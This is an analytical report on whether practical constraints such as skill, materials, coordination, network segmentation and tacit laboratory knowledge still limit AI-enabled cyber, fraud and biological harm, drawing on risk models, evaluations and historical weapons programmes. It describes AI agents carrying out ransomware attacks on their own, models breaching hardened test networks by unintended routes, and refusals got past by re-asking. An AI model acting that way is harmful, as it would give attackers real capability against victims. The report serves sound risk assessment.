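# Logistical and human constraints as a brake on AI-enabled harm

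## What it means for practical constraints to slow harm

An AI system can explain a laboratory procedure to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, but that person must still carry it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, lists two recent trials that show the difference. In one, 57 novices did biology tasks at a computer, and help from AI models raised their accuracy about fourfold. In the other, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it helped modestly at intermediate stages.

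The trials set different tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure hands-on skill alone. It still illustrates a recurring question in research on AI misuse and accidents. If AI can supply much of the knowledge and planning behind a crime, an attack or a large failure, how much do the remaining requirements still limit harm?

A constraint is anything other than knowledge or planning that an actor needs and may lack: skill, materials, money, helpers, time, secrecy or access. The brake is the effect of constraints on harm, which may be to make harmful events fewer, smaller or later. A real constraint can still be a weak brake, as when a burglar needs a van but can easily rent one.

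Uplift is how much better someone does with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of a person with AI and H is the performance of the same kind of person without it. A value of 1 means that AI adds nothing. The ratio has no units, so it is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the starting point. A novice who goes from one success in a hundred tries to five has an uplift of 5, while an expert who goes from fifty to seventy-five has an uplift of only 1.5, despite gaining 25 successes to the novice's four.

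Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what was tested, on which task, and against which baseline.

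### Five kinds of constraint

The constraints fall into five rough kinds.

- Skill: a novice who can recite a protocol may still spoil the sample.
- Materials and equipment: a supplier may refuse to sell a regulated chemical to a stranger.
- Organisation and labour: a fraud ring needs people to run its accounts, and they may quit, steal or talk.
- Other people's consent or attention: a forged video has no effect until somebody watches it and believes it.
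- Institutional delay: a hospital that takes a year to approve new software also takes a year to expose its patients to that software's faults.

AI affects practical constraints unequally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a schematic formula in which a person's effective capability depends on their own capability, the AI's capability, and X, the outside access available to the two together. The formula is not quantified, and it allows for AI help that makes things worse, but it is useful for sorting the constraints. Skill is part of the person's own capability, and a better model may make up for some of what is missing. Materials fall under X, which a better model changes only if it helps someone obtain them. Consent and institutional delay do not appear in the formula because they depend on people other than the actor.

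AI developers already rely on some of these constraints when they decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which allows the company to consider a threat actor's ability to obtain "computers, restricted materials, or lab facilities". The company acknowledges in a footnote that money may become less of a barrier as the cost of training and adapting models falls. If such barriers are weaker than a developer assumes, it will correspondingly underestimate the risk of releasing a model.

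### Novices, experts, groups and states

A constraint that stops one actor may be trivial for another. A lone novice lacks most of what is on the list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, and that expertise and physical execution still hold them back. But "novice" covers a wide range. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the lowest skill level is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who already has much more technical skill than most people.

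Unlike a novice, a trained expert has tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and is hard to put into words. But the expert may lack a second specialism, time, or a way to order supplies without drawing notice. AI can help with the second specialism and save some of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is still disputed whether dangerous capabilities mostly make such people more efficient or mostly bring in newcomers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, allows for both non-experts making existing weapons and experts making more novel ones. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts disagree considerably over how seriously to take the threat, especially from "lone wolf" attackers.

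Criminal groups can pool skills and equipment, so they are better placed to turn information into an operation, but they also have to coordinate their members and are more exposed to informers. States have money, laboratories, specialists and protection from their own police. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that states will gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a high base, but that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once specialists with advanced facilities use it. Insiders can be dangerous without comparable skill or resources, because an employee with a pass and a login is already past controls that would stop a far more skilled outsider.

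*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades these actors on six separate attributes. One is technical sophistication, which ranges from people who can only type prompts to people who can alter a model's inner workings. Recent cases support this approach. After a year of investigating how attackers use AI, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found patterns that challenge the habit of judging an attacker's danger by technical sophistication. Anthropic, their employer, later concluded in a threat report that AI had removed the skill advantage that once separated state hackers from lone criminals, as CyberScoop reported in September 2026. That finding covers only hacking skill, and state hackers still have the advantages of a salary and little fear of arrest at home.

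### Agents and open-weight models

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. Because agents do part of the work, they can reduce the need for human labour as well as knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* warns that agents could sustain large-scale crime without human oversight. Agents also often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does as a chatbot, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

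Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so its developer cannot recall it, ban a user or keep the safeguards in place. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers got past one such model's occasional refusals by asking again. But an analyst at the security firm Expel told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because running a large open-weight model takes technical expertise and computing power (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026).

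AI capabilities have advanced quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, the best agents often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from October 2026.

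### Two positions

People who expect the constraints to hold point out that would-be attackers seldom lacked only information. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite on biological and chemical weapons argue that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and so takes time to spread into use. Patterns of criminal adoption give this view some support. TRM Labs (2026), a company that traces cryptocurrency, rates the use of AI across crypto-related crime at 54 out of 100, with scams well ahead and narcotics still at the earliest stage. A scam can run almost entirely on messages, whereas a drug trade has to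 move goods. Criminals who do adopt AI also make mistakes with it. In a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer, the ransom demand may have carried a bitcoin address that the AI had invented, and the attacker failed to encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable form, so the victim had little reason to pay.

The opposing view is that these limits are temporary. JadePuffer was the work of a single hacker, whose AI agents wrote the exploit code, stole the data and negotiated with the victim. Axios describes another lone attacker who did weeks of work in 72 hours. Redbord, an executive at TRM Labs, told a committee of the US Congress in 2025 that computing power was about to replace human coordination as the bottleneck for crime. His employer sells tools against such crime, but others have made similar arguments. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025) reports that small crews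 can now run schemes that once took the resources of a state, while local police have the training and funding to chase only one case at a time. AI can also give increasingly good advice on physical work, though a person still has to do it. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, model scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

People who expect AI to erode practical constraints rely heavily on evidence from computer crime, where an AI agent can perform the steps itself, while those who expect the constraints to last rely heavily on evidence from laboratories and physical goods. Both can be right about those areas. The harder disagreement is over how many of the remaining steps AI will come to perform, and how soon, which matters because an operation can fail at any one of its steps.

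### Fewer, smaller or later

"Practical constraints limit the harm" can mean that they reduce the number of harmful events, cap the size of the worst one, or only delay the harm. People conflate these claims, although each needs its own evidence.

Counts of attempts and the share that succeed are the useful data for measuring the number of events. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it, where each total is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker. If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the attempts each one makes, volume uplift is six. If a constraint stops 99 of every 100 attempts, an increase from 100 to 600 attempts a year raises the number that succeed from one to six, so harm rises sixfold even though the constraint is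 as strong as before.

The number of attacks is a poor guide to how much harm they do. TRM Labs recorded 201 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but 4% of them, about eight incidents, caused 75% of the losses. A constraint that stopped all the others would have cut losses by only a quarter. Testing whether constraints limit the worst case therefore requires looking at the largest attacks and who carried them out. In the cyber-risk model, "target uplift" means that AI enables an attacker who used to hit small victims to take on richer and possibly better-defended ones. The model has no simple equation for this, which reflects how much harder it is to estimate the size of attacks than their number.

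A single trial cannot show whether a practical constraint is lasting or only delays harm. The result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices is equally consistent with a lasting limit and with one that a model two years newer would remove. To tell which it is, researchers would have to repeat the same trial, with similar people and tasks, as models improve. The existing studies do not form such a series. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with its Claude 3 model found no significant uplift, and a later trial with Claude Opus 4 measured a 2.53-fold uplift, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing the estimates directly because designs and participants vary so much across this literature.

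### What the absence of disasters shows

No AI-enabled attack has yet caused a catastrophe, but for events this rare, that is only weak evidence that the constraints are holding. As an invented example, suppose that a certain kind of mass-casualty attack used to happen once in fifty years on average, and that AI has made it five times as frequent, or once in ten. In 2025, several developers first added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so the relevant period is about two years. If attacks occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rate × t), which is e^(−0.04), or 96%, at the old rate and e^(−0.2), or 82%, at the new one. Two years without an attack are therefore nearly as likely at the new rate as at the old one. At the usual 95% level of confidence, they rule out only rates above about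 one and a half attacks a year.

Changes in common crimes are easier to detect. If police record ten thousand frauds of some type every year, a doubling becomes visible within weeks, and a steady count would be evidence that something is holding the numbers down. But the records can mislead. Victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and a rise in recorded cyberattacks may reflect better detection. Even a large increase in actual crime may have causes other than AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% increase in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations over a year, but judge that AI's part in the wider growth of data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They are more confident about phishing and deepfakes, where they judge that AI very likely contributed.

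For rare attacks, controlled trials and failed attempts are more informative than a lack of attacks, because they can show which step stopped the person. Both kinds of evidence are scarce. A realistic trial of weapons work could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless tasks that resemble the real ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments often classify what they know about failed attempts.

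## How one remaining hard step limits a whole operation

Knowing which step stopped an attacker is only useful if one also knows how much that step holds back the total. Risk analysts usually begin with a product of four terms:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is 50 × 20 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $2 million a year. Because the terms multiply, AI that doubled three of them would make the harm eight times as great.

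A step that AI does not help with can limit the whole operation. A slow step limits the number of attempts, an unreliable one limits the chance of success, and one with little capacity limits how many attempts a group can complete. These limits differ greatly in strength, so the claim that "the hard part remains" is of little use until someone specifies what makes that part hard.

### Time, probability and throughput

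Suppose an operation needs 80 days of research, planning and writing software, plus 20 days for a step that AI cannot speed up. (The numbers here and in the examples that follow are illustrative.) If AI makes the 80 days of work 20 times faster, the operation takes 20 + 80/20 = 24 days instead of 100. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the whole operation can never become more than five times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. The greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that cannot be sped up, here 1/0.2 = 5.

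Most of that gain comes from the first 20-fold speedup. Going from 20 times faster to 1,000 times faster saves less than four more days. But cutting the operation from 100 days to 24 lets a group that works without a break make about 15 attempts a year instead of fewer than four. If nothing else changes, expected harm rises fourfold, even though the hard step takes as long as before.

It also matters whether the 20 days are spent working or waiting. Waiting delays the first attack but barely limits the number that follow, because someone waiting for a delivery can start several operations in the same week. Someone who has to work at a bench for all 20 days can run only one operation at a time.

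Probability works differently. If an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, the chances multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an operation depends on four steps that each have a 0.5 chance of success and one that has a 0.1 chance, its overall chance of success is 0.5⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.6%. If AI raises the four easier steps to 0.9, the overall chance becomes 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 6.6%. That is about ten times higher, even though the hard step hasn't changed. But the hard step still limits the overall chance to 10%, even if the other four steps become certain.

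The hard step therefore sets a ceiling, and how much that restrains anyone depends on how far below the ceiling they start. At the outset, the four easier steps together had more room for improvement (a factor of 16) than the hard step (a factor of 10). Once each of them reaches 0.9, they have only a factor of about 1.5 left. The hard step is the binding constraint, the one that currently limits the operation, only from that point on.

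A long chain can also be difficult even if no single step is hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 3% of the time, but at 99% per step it would succeed 72% of the time. A small improvement in general reliability can therefore have the same effect as removing a barrier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. That would imply a reliability of about 96% per step if all the steps were equally hard and independent.

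The third kind of limit is throughput, and here the output equals the capacity of the narrowest stage:

output = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A fraud group might be able to write to 10,000 people a day and hold 300 conversations, but receive only 30 payments because it has a limited number of money mules (people who lend their accounts to criminals). It completes 30 frauds a day. If AI lets it write to 100,000 people and hold 3,000 conversations, it still completes 30. With more willing victims than it can process, the group may choose the richest, which raises the damage per fraud, but it can't complete more frauds until it finds more accounts.

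In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the research group SaferAI estimated how many attacks a ten-person ransomware gang could attempt. It put the average attempt, including those that fail early, at a little over four days of one person's work, so six members working on attacks could make about six attempts a week. SaferAI halved that figure because it doubted that a group of ten could organise so many. If that guess is right, AI that only speeds up the hacking would add few attempts, because coordination would still limit the total. But the guess is weakly supported. Historical figures pointed to about 350 attempts a year, more than twice what three a week would allow, and SaferAI settled on 200.

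### Getting round the hard step

In all three formulas, an attacker must face the hard step once, in a fixed form, but attackers have several ways to avoid that.

One way around this limit is to try again. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Twenty tries raise the 0.6% chance in the earlier example to about 12%, and the 6.6% chance to about 74%, far above the 10% ceiling on a single try. Retrying is easy when an attempt means pointing software at another company, and hard when it means weeks in a laboratory and another order of materials.

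The retry sum is too optimistic for the attacker when the tries depend on one another. Suppose that "a 10% chance at the hard step" really means that one actor in ten can do the step every time and the other nine never can. The nine gain nothing from persistence, so the average chance of success over all ten cannot exceed 10% however often they try. Or suppose that each failure carries a one-in-five risk of alerting somebody who then stops the attacker for good. Both kinds of dependence make a large difference over 20 tries:

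| Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Easier steps at 0.5 | Easier steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Every try is independent | 12% | 74% |
| Only one actor in ten can ever do the hard step | 7% | 10% |
| Each failure has a one-in-five chance of ending the campaign | 3% | 26% |

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. People learn from failure, and an intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often reuse it. Switching targets makes attempts more independent if the victim's defences were the obstacle, but not if the attacker lacked skill. AISI's simulated network made retries unusually easy because it had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off security alerts. A 30% success rate per attempt would give a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but that figure should not be applied to a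 monitored network.

An attacker can also buy the missing step. Specialist brokers sell stolen logins, and the operators of ransomware services lend their software to "affiliates" for about a fifth of the ransom. The buyer no longer needs the skill but does need money and a reputation. Cybersecurity experts whom SaferAI consulted said that the hardest barrier to becoming an affiliate is getting accepted, rather than anything technical. LockBit, once the largest such service, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. A market can also make many criminals depend on the same few sellers. By the same experts' account, the top eight brokers are responsible for 80% of all the access for sale, so police who arrest a few of them would obstruct many unconnected criminals.

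Attackers can also choose a route that avoids the hard step. If a second method works 40% of the time and the attacker can try both, the chance of success at that stage rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.4 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.46, assuming the two are independent. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but it increasingly just steals the data and threatens to publish it. This tends to bring in less money than doing both, but it removes a technically demanding stage. Choosing an easier victim has a similar effect. In these cases, the hard step reduces the damage from each successful attack but not the number of attacks.

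Finally, AI may come to do the hard step itself. If this happens after the other steps have become fast and reliable, harm can jump. In the time example, speeding up the remaining 20 days of work by the same factor of 20 cuts the operation from 24 days to five. In the probability example, raising the hard step's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the operation's from 6.6% to 59%. The fraud group, with its idle capacity for 3,000 conversations, could go from 30 frauds a day to 300 as soon as it had ten times as many accounts. Improving the easier stages barely increases the group's output while accounts are scarce, so harm can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply.

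A better tool for the hard step may be added software rather than a better model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which only Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network, until a cheap piece of added software closed the gap between the models. One consultancy's test is thin evidence, but it suggests caution about claims that a step is beyond current models, because such a claim may be true only of the way the models were run.

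### The risk chain in biology

Researchers on biological risk used this kind of arithmetic before the current generation of AI. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with many. They modelled an attack as a chain of N independent steps, where an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Weak actors nearly always fail a step, strong ones nearly always pass, and in between a little more power makes a large difference. Power in the model follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

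In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attack that did occur would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. In an invented example, one strong actor passes each step 90% of the time, and 1,000 weak actors each pass each step 20% of the time. Over six steps, the strong actor can expect 0.53 successes and all the weak ones together 0.06. With only three steps, the strong actor's figure rises to just 0.73, while the weak actors' combined figure rises to 8. Sandberg and Nelson's model shows the same reversal, with weaker actors quickly overtaking stronger ones as the likely source of an attack when fewer steps are necessary. AI that makes some steps trivial shortens the chain, so it can change who is dangerous even if it does little for the most capable actors.

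They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint. Montague (2023) built a reply on that point in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He argues that, for an engineered agent with global consequences, finding out how the agent would spread in the real world is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He thinks neither biotechnology nor AI makes this much easier, because nobody can calculate the missing data or collect it in a laboratory, and an actor who skips the step has to make up for it with just as much effort elsewhere. He concludes that only a well-resourced programme that set out to do harm could succeed, and that governments should look for the large traces such a programme leaves instead of policing access for thousands of biologists.

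If Montague is right, none of the usual ways around the hard step will work. But his ratios come from reasoning, not measurement, and he explicitly offers the theory as a substitute for missing data. The argument also covers only novel agents that spread over large areas, so it gives little reassurance about smaller attacks. The 2020 paper's main result was that weak actors make up most of the danger only when the chain is short, but Montague presents it as finding that they do so in general. He therefore disagrees with Sandberg and Nelson less than he suggests, and mostly about whether the hardest step can ever be eliminated.

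### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

The most detailed attempt to put estimates into the risk formula for AI is SaferAI's, published in December 2025. It covers nine scenarios, from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing weapons designs. For each, SaferAI estimated the four terms of the formula in a world without useful AI. It divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics, such as getting in, running code and moving from machine to machine. SaferAI then asked how each estimate would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

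Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached answered that question through a Delphi process, in which participants make estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. For each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Each expert therefore had 50 sets of estimates to fill in per round. This took so much effort that the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

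In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the remaining hard step is getting victims to pay. The model's most likely values without AI are ten groups each making 200 attempts a year. The attackers get in 60% of the time, and the success rates for the steps that follow are 50% for running their code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for disabling the victim's systems. About 30% of victims then pay. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 3%, or some 65 paid ransoms a year. SaferAI itself draws thousands of random samples from each range of estimates, because multiplying best guesses ignores how lopsided the ranges are. If AI made all five technical steps certain, the success rate would rise about ninefold, but only to 30%, because victims may still have backups, insurers or a policy of not paying. The simulated experts thought AI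 would hardly change the share who pay. The human panel was more divided, partly because nobody could say whether a model that is good at hacking is also good at negotiating. Even victims who refuse to pay the ransom have to pay for recovery, so this step limits the criminals' income more than the total harm.

Estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of late 2025, and higher still with AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. With the late-2025 AI, the largest increase was in the amateur's phishing scheme. Estimated risk fell in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts attributed this to AI tools misleading capable attackers or getting in their way, but part of the fall is an artefact of how the experts gave their estimates. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's,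 which cuts off the high values and so lowers the average.

No single factor drove the increases in every scenario. The factor that mattered most in one was insignificant in another, and more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks bring more risk of detection and need more infrastructure. This fits the idea that practical constraints limit the volume of attacks, but the evidence is a language model's judgment rather than observations of criminals.

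The human panel's reasoning supports the warning about sudden jumps. For getting in, the experts expected AI to make little difference at first, then a large difference, then little further difference. For disabling the victim's systems, they expected AI's effect to stay flat at first and then rise sharply. For running code, they expected a smoother rise. These curves plot AI's effect against the difficulty of the tasks it can do rather than time, so they don't show when any jump would come.

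SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, with good reason. Data on failed attacks is scarce, because attackers do not publish it and victims often notice nothing. The models leave out any improvement in defences, which exaggerates the risk, and assume that attackers can get past an AI developer's safeguards. They also treat every step as either a complete success or a failure. Rare catastrophic losses are probably given too little weight, because experts find it hard to include them in an average. On the one scenario that both the human and the simulated panel assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. However, their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The eight scenarios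 without a human panel may therefore understate the effect of AI. Methods for checking simulated panels are still new. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes one, cites earlier work in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings.

### Network segmentation as a barrier

Network segmentation divides a network into zones so that an intruder in one cannot freely reach the others. The simulated experts in the exercise agreed that AI could not overcome this hard step at any level of capability, because the obstacle is the design of the victim's network rather than the attacker's lack of skill. The human experts reached no such consensus, and their estimates for moving through a network varied widely. Some thought AI would struggle to outdo skilled people there, while others pointed out that a model able to do hours of trial and error could help a great deal, at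 least until the errors set off an alarm.

Even if the simulated experts were right, segmentation would limit attackers only modestly in the scenario they were assessing. Attackers without AI already got through the network 65% of the time, so removing the obstacle would raise their success by only about half. The human panel also noted that most small firms have little segmentation. Where segmentation does exist, it can be crossed. SaferAI's own scenarios for attacks on electricity companies include state hackers moving from one protected zone to another, and cite real intrusions as precedents.

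AI results since then have weakened the claim without testing it directly. After Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in April 2026, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model had also failed to complete a second simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By mid-May, Mythos had completed the second simulation too, in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

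AISI then built harder networks. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through it in every completed run, without human help and by routes the designers had not intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. This change closely resembles the flat stretch and sudden rise that the human panel had expected for some steps. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

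AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they measure capability rather than what a customer could do with the public versions. They also measure success against a whole set of defences, so isolating the effect of segmentation would require running the same model on two copies of a network, one divided into zones and one not. Still, the claim that AI cannot overcome segmentation "regardless of capability" is now hard to defend for zones connected and guarded by software, because a model that finds unplanned routes through a hardened network may also find one through a badly configured boundary. The claim remains plausible for equipment with no connection to any other network, where an attacker would first need somebody inside the building.

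## Hands-on skill in the biology laboratory

An AI agent can break into a computer network by itself, but in biology somebody still has to handle living material. Cells die when a novice mishandles them, cultures become contaminated, and written protocols seldom explain how to notice these problems in time. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, have long argued that the need for this kind of tacit knowledge has held back the development of biological weapons, even where information and equipment were plentiful. Researchers have recently begun to test part of that argument by comparing how novices perform in a laboratory with and without AI.

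### What written instructions leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that scientists rely on sensory and conceptual knowledge as well as explicit information. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, draws on sociologists who later studied scientists at work. H. M. Collins described how people acquire tacit knowledge through trial and error or by working alongside someone who already has it. Michael Lynch found that even highly skilled scientists could not perform some published techniques without training in the laboratory that introduced them. Experts also tend to stop noticing a skill once it becomes routine, so they leave it out when they write up the method.

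Vogel's main example is a 2002 experiment in which virologists in New York State built a poliovirus from commercially available materials. The publication alarmed policymakers, who feared that terrorists could do the same. But the scientists had to prepare one ingredient themselves, and had learned to judge by eye and feel when it was ready. According to Vogel, people without that skill failed to repeat the experiment even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

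The failures show that the published method was incomplete, but the missing part may still have been possible to describe. Scientists rarely have a reason to spell out such cues for strangers. Much of the later argument about AI depends on whether such knowledge is merely unwritten or cannot be written down.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case from a weapons programme is Soviet. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent them to other sites for production. Staff there received extensive protocols and samples but could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. The anthrax weapon took five years at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to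 the local equipment, staff and environment took three further years of testing, and the result differed from the original design.

These were trained people with a state's money, the right documents and a working sample, so their difficulties are good evidence that documents alone are not enough to pass on a capability. But the missing know-how delayed the Soviet programme without stopping it. The task was also industrial production, which is much harder than making a small amount, so the case is weaker evidence of what one person could do on a small scale.

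Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a non-state group that sought biological weapons. It recruited scientists and had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point. Its biological weapons programme still failed. The group is known for releasing sarin, a chemical agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people.

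Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, investigated the cult's programmes, partly by interviewing members in prison. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when presenting the findings that an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found the same constraints in Aum and in South Africa's small state programme as in large programmes. She adds that secrecy makes them worse by restricting how knowledge spreads inside a group.

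Aum shows that money and science degrees do not guarantee the particular skill an operation needs. The case is weaker evidence about AI, because a failed programme can have several causes and a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes. There are also very few such cases to learn from, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out.

### The case against "de-skilling"

"De-skilling" means that a new technology lets untrained people do what once required experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes in her 2026 article that people have predicted it for each new biological technology since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and now predict it for AI. She thinks people who make these predictions overrate written information. Anyone following a protocol has to adapt it to the local water, equipment and supplies, and the same is true of instructions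 from an AI. Someone without a background in the subject also cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that AI could learn and pass on. Some of it is unconscious, so scientists may not know which of their habits make an experiment work. Some is shared across a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Even a person who made a dangerous organism would not yet have a weapon, because production, stabilisation and dissemination each need different skills. The American and Soviet programmes both had contamination problems that they could not solve at the time.

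Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about later stages is hard to dismiss, because most studies of AI cover only the early ones. The historical record is less decisive, because Soviet technicians could not photograph a failing culture and ask a machine what had gone wrong. She herself wants analysts to stop speculating and observe what scientists who use AI can do in real experiments. Nobody has done this with scientists on a large scale, but one group has done it with novices.

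### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the organisers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, with access to AI blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

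The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used safe materials. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol and no teaching except on safety. They picked their own materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

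The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The table combines figures from the paper with rounded figures from Active Site's summary.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
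| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

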